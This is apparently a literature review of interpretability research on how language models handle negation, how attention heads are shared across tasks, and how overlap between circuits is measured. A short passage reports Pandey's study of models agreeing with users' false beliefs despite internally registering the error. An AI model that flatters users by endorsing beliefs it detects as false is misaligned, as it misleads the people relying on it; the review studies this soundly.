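In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" The negated version, "What is not the capital of Spain?", has one answer to avoid and many acceptable ones. Their 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions come from six existing benchmarks that cover facts, logical reasoning and questions about images.

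Among questions that a model first answered correctly, the share whose answer changed under negation ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to 62.6% for Gemma 3-27B. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna (48.0%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (60.3%), fell within this range. When the answer changed, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city when the first answer was a city.

Some of these failures may reflect how strange the questions are. Someone who types "What is not the capital of Spain?" has probably made a mistake, and a model trained to be helpful might reasonably answer "Madrid". But two patterns suggest that the failures have other causes too. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. They also favoured certain answers under negation, and were especially likely to fail when the favoured answer was the one they had to avoid.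 In Gemma 3-12B, the answer changed in 53.2% of cases when the original answer differed from the favoured one, and in 34.2% when they were the same.

Yoon and colleagues examined Gemma 3-12B most closely, using cases where negation had worked. They first swapped the information that one group of tokens passes to another through attention, and measured how far this moved the model back towards its original answer. They used the same kind of ratio as Zheng and Shi's recovery, applied to the gap between the log-probabilities of the new and original answers. A score of 100% means the swap completely undid the negation's effect on this gap.

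The direct path from "not" to the final token accounted for only 1.3%. The path from "not" to words like "the capital of" accounted for 15.1%, mostly in layers 8 to 11, and the path from those words to the final token accounted for 21.9%, in layers 22 to 25. This agrees with the route Zhou and colleagues proposed, where "not" first affects the phrase it applies to and then the end of the prompt. This path measurement is better evidence for that route than a classifier because it measures an effect on the answer.

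The signal that reaches the final token is similar across questions. Yoon and colleagues averaged the difference between the negated and original activations over many questions and subtracted this average at layer 24. The original answer then came back in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction. The signal therefore seems to mean something like "negated", and the later layers still have to compute another answer.

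According to Yoon and colleagues, the later layers handle negation in three ways. Some heads retrieve less of the original answer. L31H13, for example, normally attends to "Spain" and supports "Madrid", but attends to "Spain" much less under negation. Other heads, such as L26H3, attend more to words like "the capital of" and promote the whole category of answers. MLP neurons then promote a particular member of the category, such as "Paris".

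To test these components, they restored their outputs on negated prompts to what they had been without the negation.

| Restored in Gemma 3-12B | Shift towards the original answer | Same number of random components |
|---|---|---|
| L31H13, only what it takes from words like "Spain" | 0.8% | – |
| Five heads whose attention changes most | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| The five heads and 256 neurons | 35.2% | 2.2% |

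The five heads and the neurons clearly matter, since restoring both brought back the original answer in 56.3% of cases. But almost two thirds of the change in the gap remained, so much of the negation mechanism must lie elsewhere. L31H13 illustrates reduced retrieval well, but restoring what it takes from words like "Spain" raises the probability of the original answer by only about 14%.

The components' labels also oversimplify their measured effects. L25H8 looks like a category head because it supports words from the right category both with and without negation, but its largest measured effect is to suppress the original answer, which became more than four times as probable when Yoon and colleagues removed the head. When they doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative by 1.06. The neurons are said to favour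 the alternative, but it gained only relative to the original answer, which looks more like suppression than promotion.

### When the correction is too weak

The same components respond to negation when the model wrongly repeats its answer, but less strongly. On factual questions, L31H13's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this difference, because it also appeared within 150 questions where the model succeeded with some forms of negation and failed with others. On those questions, the head's attention was 8.5% in the successes and 16.2% in the failures.

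How much L31H13 attends to words like "Spain" is a good indicator of whether negation will succeed, but it has little influence on the outcome. In 606 failures, Yoon and colleagues removed everything that five heads, including L31H13, took from such words, and the model still repeated its answer in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the 256 neurons' response to negation reduced repetition to 58.6%, and combining the two interventions reduced it to 57.6%. When the question had no negation, these heads did not support the original answer more strongly in the failures than in the successes.

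The interventions on neurons suggest that the model often moves in the right direction but not far enough. Yoon and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It takes the change that "not" causes in the model's own logits, multiplies it by some $\beta\ge 1$, and trains the model to produce the result:

$$\text{logit}(x)+\beta\,\big[\text{logit}(x_{\text{neg}})-\text{logit}(x)\big]$$

The required margin grew with the model's confidence in the original answer. The rate of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on the benchmark used for training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five others. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample alternatives raised this rate about as much, but the model then kept repeating the same few answers. The success of amplification is consistent with the diagnosis that the correction is too weak, though training may also have changed the mechanism itself.

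### Does the type of prompt explain the difference?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the middle layers build a representation that depends on the negated concept, such as "solid" from "not a gas". Yoon and colleagues argue instead that the later layers keep the category and move towards a default member of it, largely regardless of which answer the negation rules out.

The prompts could explain this. A substance that is "not a gas" is usually a solid or a liquid, while "not Madrid" leaves every other city in the world. A model could therefore build an informative representation in the first case but not the second, even if it used the same heads for both.

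The two explanations of failure also overlap. Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that overrides negation, while Yoon and colleagues blame a correction that is too weak to overturn the original answer. In both cases, the components that support the answer that would be right without "not" outweigh those that oppose it. Switching off attention helped much more for Zhou and colleagues, but they switched off all heads in up to half of the layers, while Yoon and colleagues removed part of the output of five.

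Both studies tested a version of Llama 3.1-8B. Yoon and colleagues found that subtracting the negation signal in the Instruct version had its largest effect at layer 13, next to the layer-14 peak that Zhou and colleagues found in the base version. Similar layers may handle both types of prompt, but the studies also differ in their models, in whether those models had instruction training, and in their methods. Neither team has run both sets of prompts through one model with the same head-by-head ablations, which would separate these factors.

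Translation is a third type of prompt, in which the model has to preserve a negation and doesn't need an alternative answer. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations for sentences like "We will finish the chapter tonight" from those for their negated versions, then averaged the differences to get a direction for "not". Adding this direction while a model translated an ordinary sentence usually made the translation negative, and subtracting it from a negated sentence usually removed the negation. A direction from English also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single sparse-autoencoder latent at layer 13 was enough to add a negation to 84% of English sentences and remove one from 91% of negated ones.

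This makes it more plausible that models have a general signal for "not" that later components use differently depending on the task. The matching layer number is weak evidence, however, because Nguyen and colleagues intervened on the tokens of the sentence to be translated, while the other two teams found their layer-13 and layer-14 effects at the end of the prompt. They also worked on the residual stream, so their experiments don't show which heads read or write the signal.

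Instructions such as "Do not mention the Eiffel Tower" also contain "not", but they restrict what the model may write instead of changing what is true. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (*Don't Think of the White Bear*, 2025) gave Llama 3 8B such instructions and removed its heads one at a time. The heads that most strongly suppressed the forbidden word were in layers 8 to 13, and those that most strongly promoted it were in layers 12 to 17. Zhou and colleagues found a similar order, with a mechanism for negation followed by a shortcut.

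The promoting heads may have little to do with negation, though. The instruction introduces the forbidden word, so contextual entrainment alone would make the model more likely to produce it. Mann and colleagues' comparison prompts omit the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. An instruction to *mention* the Eiffel Tower would be a better control.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared forbidden words with words the prompt only mentions. In Llama 3.1 8B, most heads attended slightly less to the forbidden words, but L14H4 attended to them more, by about 7 percentage points. This head may track what the model must avoid, or it may make the word harder to avoid.

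### A negation circuit in GPT-2?

The most specific claim about negation heads concerns a much smaller model. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, report that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 small, most notably L5H11 and L4H4, form a circuit for negation. Their evidence rests on a score that compares the probability of the same target word $t$ after an affirmative beginning $a$ and a negated one $n$:

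$$\text{NES}=\log P(t\mid a)-\log P(t\mid n)$$

Al Mofael and colleagues treat a negative score as correct and a positive one as a failure. For true statements, the signs should be reversed. For example, a model that handles "not" correctly should give "Paris" a lower probability after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which produces a positive score.

For capital cities, every example has a positive score, and the paper reports a failure rate of 100%. The mean score of 2.04 means that the target is about eight times as probable without the negation as with it. If the targets are the true capitals, GPT-2 small responds to "not" in the right direction every time. The right sign is less clear for sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", which the paper uses to search for the heads.

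When Al Mofael and colleagues set the selected heads to zero in the negated sentences, the score rose. The affirmative term stays the same, so a higher score means that the target became *less* probable after the negation, and that the heads had been making it more probable despite the negation. Al Mofael and colleagues instead took the higher score as a loss of sensitivity to negation. The heads might be an early kind of shortcut head, or they might simply help the model predict any sensible next word. Ablating random heads had almost no effect, which shows that the selected heads matter more than most, but not that they matter for negation in particular. Removing them from the affirmative sentences too would be one way to test this.

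After the ablation, Al Mofael and colleagues performed what they call a rescue, inserting the heads' outputs from the *affirmative* sentence. A rescue would normally put back what the ablation removed, which should return behaviour to normal. Their intervention instead moved the score even further from its starting point. They interpret this as proof that the heads are sufficient to bring back an affirmative bias.

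That reading has two problems. First, the heads were selected by inserting affirmative outputs and ranking the heads by how much the score changed, so the rescue largely repeats the selection test on new sentences. Second, if the heads carried affirmative evidence, inserting it should make the target more probable and lower the score, but the score rose. Either the heads carry something else, or the reported numbers don't follow the formula.

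The result on outside data is inconclusive. On the public dataset xNot360, ablating the same heads lowered the mean score from 0.762 to 0.755, and the rescue raised it to 0.764. The ablation made the target only about 0.7% more probable. Al Mofael and colleagues describe this as a smaller effect of the same circuit, although it has the opposite sign. They tentatively suggest that removing the heads helps the model respect negation in their own sentences and harms it on xNot360, but their own scoring convention implies the reverse in both cases.

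They also describe xNot360 as 360 naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. But *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, explains that the pairs come from templates and that only 180 pair a sentence with its negation. The other 180 are meant to trick models. For instance, "If I do not study hard, I will not pass the bar exam" isn't the negation of "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam". An average over all 360 pairs therefore can't show how a model handles negation.

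### Function vectors

Other researchers have asked whether a few heads can carry a whole operation, such as turning a word into its opposite, in a form that works in other prompts. The evidence comes from prompts that teach a task through examples, such as "old → young, small → big, fast →". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the idea that certain heads compress the task into one vector. Adding this vector to an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task there, according to the summary in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

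To find the heads, researchers insert each head's average output from the example prompts into a prompt without examples, and measure how much the right answer gains. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a_{l,h}$ of the best heads $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a_{l,h}$$

They then add $v$ to the residual stream of a new prompt at the last token.

A function vector for opposites must trigger a computation in later layers that treats different words differently, because it can't simply be the difference between a word and its opposite. If adding $v$ to the embedding of "hot" gave "cold", adding it again would have to give "hot", so $2v=0$ and $v$ would have to be zero. The same reasoning suggests that a general signal for "not" can't contain the answer and has to interact with the negated concept.

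Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether function vectors form for two parts of understanding negation: finding the negation word in a sentence and finding its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". They tested GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B on sentences from real reviews, with ten examples per prompt. They built the function vectors from the ten best heads, and also tried task vectors, which come from the whole residual stream.

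The tests of the vectors used only sentences where the model had succeeded with examples in the prompt. The vectors replaced those examples well for finding the negation word, with accuracies of about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. For identifying the scope of the negation, accuracy was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector and the answer format.

The vector may have scored well just by making the model output "not", without finding anything in the sentence. Always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the sentences, slightly more than either model got right even with ten examples. That share could be higher in the vector's test, which kept only the sentences that the model had got right. Testing the vector separately on sentences with "no" or "n't" would show whether it does more than make the model output "not".

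Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may have done badly on scope because models struggle with the concept, or because a single vector is a poor way to convey a task whose answer is several words long. Answer length can't be the full explanation, because the vectors also did badly when the model only had to give the last word of the scope.

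## Heads shared between different tasks

L10H7 in GPT-2 small has already come up in three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), prompts that misstate a fact, and reversing a sentiment. In each task, it attends to a word in the prompt and makes the model less likely to repeat that word, so it seems to have the same function in all three. Studies that compare whole circuits often start by counting the heads that two circuits share, which is weaker evidence of a shared function.

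### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two tasks' circuits with the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in at least one of the circuits. Some divide by the size of the smaller circuit instead. If a circuit of 10 heads lies inside a circuit of 30, the Jaccard overlap is 33% and the second measure is 100%.

Neither percentage means much without a chance baseline. If one draws $K_A$ and $K_B$ heads at random from a model with $N$ heads, the expected number in both sets is

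$$\frac{K_A K_B}{N}$$

Among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, two random sets of 72 share 36 on average, a Jaccard overlap of 33%, while two random sets of 12 share one, an overlap of about 4%. An overlap of 33% is therefore far above chance for sets of 12, though not for sets of 72. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with random sets for a model's heads before and after instruction tuning. With ten heads per set, 95% of random pairs of sets shared at most one head, an overlap of about 5%.

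Tied scores can also inflate the count of shared heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes circuits in which many heads had exactly the same score. Head overlap was high when a fixed rule chose among the tied heads, presumably because the rule kept choosing the same ones, but fell to about 0.03 when the choice was random.

Some heads matter for almost any task, so an unrelated task is a better baseline than random heads. Li and Subramani found three heads in the circuits of all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. One of them, L4H10, attends 7.9 times as much to the start-of-text token as to the prompt. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads by how much their output changes when a statement is false instead of true, once for statements on their own and once for beliefs that a user expresses. Pandey kept the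 top $\sqrt{N}$ heads for each task, so chance predicts about one shared head. The two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B, and 40% to 87% across twelve models. But tasks about sentiment or topic, which have nothing to do with truth, still overlapped at four to seven times the chance level.

Ratios to chance can make an overlap seem larger than it is. Pandey reports overlaps of up to 1,755 times chance for three tasks at once. In a model with 5,120 heads, this means the tasks share 25 of their top 72 heads. The ratio is so high because chance predicts only 0.014 shared heads.

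A real overlap doesn't show that the heads do the same thing in each task. In Pandey's third task, agreeing with opinions that have no right answer, the shared heads wrote along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors (cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14). Shared heads also may not be necessary for both tasks. When Pandey zeroed them in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time instead of 28%, but its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before, 70% after).

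### Indirect objects and coloured objects

An early and influential 2023 study by Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. The Colored Objects prompt starts with one worked example, then describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but it named the right one only 49.6% of the time.

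Merullo and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer and found a circuit with three stages. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the repetition. At the end of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads such as L11H6 attend to the "pencil" in the question and pass this information to the mover heads' queries. The mover heads then attend to the colour words and copy the one they attend to most. When they stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours.

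"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compares the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects, keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, of which 25 (78%) are in both. Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head appear only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherer heads appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads.

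There is good evidence that the mover heads also do the same work in both tasks. L15H14 and L16H15 attend to the candidate answers and raise the score of whatever they attend to. The induction and duplicate-token heads also detect a repetition in both tasks, but later heads use their signal in opposite ways, to identify which name to avoid in IOI and which object to look for in Colored Objects.

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in the same model. The circuit for naming a later year shared 17% of its components with the IOI circuit and 22% with the Colored Objects circuit, and the circuit for capital cities shared 25% with each. These percentages are relative to the size of the new circuit. On the same scale as the 78%, they would be roughly 7% to 10%, so the difference in overlap is larger than it first appears.

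On Colored Objects prompts, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colour words and the negative mover attends mostly to the first token, so none of them helps. Merullo and colleagues made all four heads split their attention between the two wrong colours, the pattern expected by analogy with IOI. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The jump in accuracy is less informative than it seems, because the researchers used their knowledge of which colours were wrong to direct the heads' attention. Pointing a negative mover at the wrong colours was bound to lower those colours' scores, and this alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The mover heads' response is better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link from inhibition heads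 to mover heads therefore works on prompts where the model doesn't normally use it.

Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task in two larger models. The lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover or negative mover heads on both tasks. The overlap between top heads can therefore understate or overstate how much two tasks rely on heads with the same functions.

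### Sequences of numbers and months

Colored Objects and IOI look quite different on the surface, whereas Lan and Barez (2023), in *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, chose tasks that are obviously alike. Their prompts for GPT-2 small contain a sequence spread over several sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Anthony was born in March." Other versions use numerals or number words instead of months.

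They removed components one at a time and kept a component if removing it lowered performance below 80% of the full model's. They then ran each circuit on every task. The table shows each circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
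| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The IOI circuit fails on all three tasks, so the sequence circuits must share something that the IOI circuit lacks. The sequence circuits aren't interchangeable, though, since the months circuit does poorly on number words.

Four heads (L0H1, L4H4, L7H11 and L9H1) matter in all three circuits, and removing any one of them lowered performance by 28% to 79%. L0H1 is a duplicate-token head that also belongs to the IOI circuit, and it probably responds to the repeated wording of the sentences. L4H4, by contrast, seems to detect sequences. In prompts with the months in order and the numerals shuffled, it attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral.

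Head L9H1 attends to the latest member of the sequence. Judging by its weights, it promotes the next number for 87% of numerals up to 100 and for 91% of number words. It doesn't promote the next month, although removing it lowers performance on months by 43%. Given "February", it sometimes promotes "third" instead. Perhaps it supplies a rank that the MLP block in the same layer turns into a month, since the model usually doesn't favour the right answer before that block. If so, the head has the same function in all three tasks, and a later component handles its output differently depending on the task.

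### The same task in English and Chinese

Translating a prompt changes almost every token but leaves the task the same. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave IOI prompts in English and Chinese to BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, and recorded how often each head made a sizeable contribution to the residual stream. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with an English task about verb tense and found a correlation of 0.48. Even the control correlation is high, which again suggests that some heads are active on almost everything.

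Zhang and colleagues then used path patching to find the important heads in each language and tested each head's role, such as name mover or S-inhibition head. Most heads had the same role in both languages. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that heads do the same work in both languages, and it agrees with the results from mGPT on IOI in four European languages.

They also compared two models that had each learned only one language, GPT-2 small and the Chinese model CPM, and found circuits with nearly the same stages. The models have no weights in common, so they can't share heads, and the similarity must come from training on a similar problem. One difference was that GPT-2 small had negative name movers, while CPM had a copy-suppression head. This difference may be smaller than it appears from the labels, since copy suppression also explains one of GPT-2 small's negative name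 movers.

In the verb task, English needs "walked" after "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", while Chinese repeats the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, L21H3 and two other heads in layer 21 promote the verb in both languages. Removing them lowered the verb in the model's ranking by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. L19H4 promotes past-tense words and is often active in English but rarely in Chinese.

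Removing two such past-tense heads, L19H4 and L19H5, hardly changed the rank of the right verb, although present-tense verbs rose by 83 places on average. Zhang and colleagues still call these heads crucial for the English task. Removing the late MLP blocks had a larger effect, cutting English accuracy from 97% to 47%, while the share of Chinese prompts with the right verb in first place stayed at about 25%.

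### Heads that name the task

People can pose the same task with an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that take part in both kinds of prompt. As in direct logit attribution, they listed the ten words that each head's output promoted most. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads promoted a description of the task instead of the answer. For example, L16H25 promoted "cities" on both prompts about Japan.

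Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task. This standard is lenient and depends on the list. Across 17 tasks, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared an average of 73% of these heads, but the heads behind function vectors mostly differ between the two. Similar tasks, such as recalling different facts, also shared many lexical task heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

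To test whether the heads do the same work on differently worded prompts, the team averaged their outputs over prompts of one style, scaled up the averages and inserted them into bare prompts like "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, had much less effect, even though the tasks share some of the heads. These results are some of the best evidence that the heads do the same work across wordings. The heads accounted for 10% of performance on some tasks and 90% on others.

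A head shared between two tasks can promote different words in each. L16H25 promotes "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital and "companies" when it asks who makes a product. L13H22 promotes "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals. Counting shared heads would class these as reuse, even though each head's outputs on its two tasks are too different for one to replace the other.

The strength of these heads' outputs also helps explain some errors. The outputs were stronger on average when the model answered correctly, and scaling them up fixed some of the failures. Ambiguous examples can activate the wrong heads. Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea could be the missile's maker or its country. Prompts like this activated the heads that link products to countries more strongly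 and the heads that link products to producers more weakly.

### Relational reasoning

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares eight tasks that combine facts in the prompt with general knowledge. In a typical prompt, John has an apple and Mary has a dog, and the model should complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". In other versions, the last sentence is negated or the model must judge whether a finished statement is true.

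Attribution patching on Vicuna-33B identified four heads that compare a statement with the facts. L14H18 and L14H46 become active on true statements, and L15H51 and L14H0 on false ones. A head counts as active when it puts its largest attention weight on a token other than the first. The two heads for true statements also appear in the circuits for completing sentences, where they respond to the worked example at the start of the prompt. Another group of induction heads then passes the signal on. Affirmative and negated tasks share these induction heads but use different heads before and after them.

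The activity of the four heads separated true statements from false ones well in a sample of 96 examples. Ni and colleagues then switched on the true heads and disabled the false heads when the right answer was "yes", and did the reverse when it was "no". Accuracy rose by 17% in Vicuna-7B, 14% in Vicuna-13B and 6% in Vicuna-33B, using each model's own true and false heads. Because the researchers supplied the answer, as they did with the coloured objects, this shows that the models use these heads' signal, but not that they normally compute it correctly.

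The heads' activity also tracks truth on other data. A small classifier given only this activity reached 87% accuracy at telling whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and 86% at telling whether factual statements were true. These results are correlational. The interventions give causal evidence that tasks share these heads, but only for the original tasks.

### General-purpose heads in translation

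In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model needs the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. The model is given several translations that differ in one word and counts as correct if it gives the right one the highest probability.

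To test a head, Maka and colleagues force it to attend to a useful cue. If the head should give a total attention of $C$ from position $i$ to a set of cue tokens $\mathcal{Y}$, they replace its score before the softmax with

$$\tilde H_{ij}=\log\left(\frac{C}{|\mathcal{Y}|(1-C)}\sum_{k\notin\mathcal{Y}}e^{H_{ik}}\right)\quad\text{for } j\in\mathcal{Y}$$

They set $C$ to 0.99 and measure the change in accuracy. Testing every head with every kind of cue would take thousands of runs, so they first estimate which ones will help. They take the loss

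$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\ \max_i P(w_i)-P(c)\big)$$

where $c$ is the right word and the $w_i$ are the wrong ones, and calculate its gradient with respect to the attention weights. Only examples that the model gets wrong contribute. The team then ran the real intervention on the most promising 3% of combinations for most phenomena, which saved more than 96% of the computation.

The study's 50 "phenomena" are combinations of four models, four target languages and four linguistic features (gender, formality, auxiliary verbs and inflection). The results for formality and inflection weren't statistically significant.

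Each model had at least one "general-purpose" head that raised accuracy when forced to attend to different cues for different features and languages. One is L17H5 in EuroLLM 1.7B (18-6 in the paper, which counts from one). This suggests that the head's output is useful for several tasks, but it doesn't show that the head normally does this work in each task. Training can produce at least some of the same improvement. When Maka and colleagues trained L17H5 to attend more to one cue, accuracy on German pronouns rose by 2.25 percentage points, compared with 3.00 when they forced its attention.

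Attention alone was a misleading measure of sharing. For gender, many heads attended strongly to the same cues in every language, but far fewer heads improved accuracy in every language. L13H8 in EuroLLM 1.7B attends from the ambiguous word's translation to the original word in all four languages, but varying that attention from 0.01 to 0.99 did not significantly change accuracy. The overlap was large by both measures only for auxiliary verbs.

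The method also worked on indirect object identification (IOI). In EuroLLM 1.7B, making head L19H11 attend to any of several names and the tokens after them increased the logit difference.

### Grammar and arithmetic

The weakest evidence about shared work comes from a search for minimal sets of heads in Gemma-9B. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, used three tasks: telling "that actress" from "that actresses", checking sums, and checking short word problems. They measured the accuracy $S$ of a simple classifier that reads the model's final layer. A set of heads $\mathcal{H}$ counts as a circuit if it is the smallest set in which any $K$ heads $\mathcal{H}'$ are enough to satisfy

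$$S\big((\mathcal{M}\setminus\mathcal{H})\cup\mathcal{H}'\big)\ \ge\ S(\mathcal{B})+\epsilon\,\big(S(\mathcal{M})-S(\mathcal{B})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the full model and $\mathcal{B}$ the model without its most important layers. With $K=10$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the ten heads need to recover only a quarter of the loss. For sums, accuracy was 0.99 in the full model and 0.55 without those layers, so 0.66 was enough.

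Chowdhary and colleagues repeated a randomised search 20 times and compared the heads it selected most often for each task. At the loosest of three cut-offs, grammar and sums had a Jaccard overlap of about 20%. At the middle one, grammar and sums overlapped by 9%, and sums and word problems by 10%. At the strictest, hardly any heads overlapped. They conclude that each task has its own "super-heads" and shares weaker heads with other tasks.

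These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the loosest cut-off keeps half of the model's heads, random sets would overlap by 33%, more than the sets for grammar and sums did. The selected heads also varied between searches, and any ten heads from a circuit are supposed to be interchangeable, so two searches could return different heads for the same task. The overlap percentages also don't show what a shared head does in either task.

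### Combining circuits

If circuits contain reusable parts, it should be possible to combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tried this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a small model they had trained on ten string edits, such as copying or reversing a sequence. Their circuits consist of single neurons in the outputs of attention and MLP modules, so the results aren't direct evidence about heads. But they clearly show that the overlap between circuits can reveal little about what those circuits do.

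| Circuit | Tested on | Jaccard overlap with that task's circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | swapping first and last | 0.42 | 1% |
| Swap first and last | reversing | 0.42 | 27% |
| Write the sequence twice | copying | 0.27 | 90% |
| Copy the sequence | writing it twice | 0.27 | 0% |

The pair of circuits with more overlap performed worse on each other's tasks, except that the copy circuit failed completely at writing a sequence twice. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show that one circuit can perform the other's task but not the reverse.

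Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one. The circuit for writing a sequence twice had 6% accuracy at copying a sequence and repeating only its last symbol, and the circuit for reversing a sequence had 0%. Merging the two raised accuracy to 78%. But the merged circuit got only 10% of reversals right, compared with 96% for the reversal circuit alone, so merging did not simply preserve each circuit's original function.

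## Whether the same head changes its role

Researchers have described L10H7 in GPT-2 small as a "negative name mover" in indirect object identification (IOI), and as a head that favours facts when the prompt states a falsehood. These labels could mean that the head has several roles, or that it follows one rule that has different effects on different prompts. There is good evidence that L10H7 follows a single rule, but some other heads seem to have unrelated functions.

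### Copy suppression in L10H7

McDougall and colleagues call the rule copy suppression. On the text "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will be "love", which is already in the text.
2. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

The head's weights support the last two steps. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

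One test of the attention step used a token's unembedding vector, the direction along which components write to predict that token, as the query. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The match was weaker when embeddings were used for both the query and the key, so the head responds to the token the model is about to predict and doesn't merely match similar tokens.

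They then measured how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text follows this rule. They built a reduced version of L10H7 that responds only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and that can only lower the logits of those tokens. The share of the head's effect that the rule explains is

$$1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

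Here $\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average difference between the normal model's output probabilities and those with the reduced head. $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the same average when the head's direct effect is replaced by its mean. The result was 76.9%, which leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. It rose to 88.1% on the 1% of text where removing the head changed the output most. McDougall and colleagues also don't explain what determines how strongly the head suppresses a token.

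The rule explains the "negative name mover" label without reference to indirect objects. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 raise the score of "Mary", so L10H7, one layer later, attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. Removing the name movers leaves L10H7 much less to suppress, so the same rule also makes it look like a backup head. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later heads after the name movers were removed.

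The rule can also explain the "fact-favouring" label. When a prompt states that Google developed the iPhone, L9H6 and L9H9 raise the score of "Google", and L10H7 lowers it. This helps "Apple", but L10H7 doesn't need any information about who developed the iPhone to have that effect. The rule also fits the earlier finding that when the prompt stated the true answer, boosting L10H7 and L11H10 made that answer less frequent.

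This extension is an inference, because McDougall and colleagues studied web text and IOI, not false statements. One could test it by removing L9H6 and L9H9 and checking whether L10H7 attends less to "Google".

### Other heads whose roles may have one explanation

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified a head that answers multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. In a broad sample of text, none of the examples that activated the head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active in code that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers.

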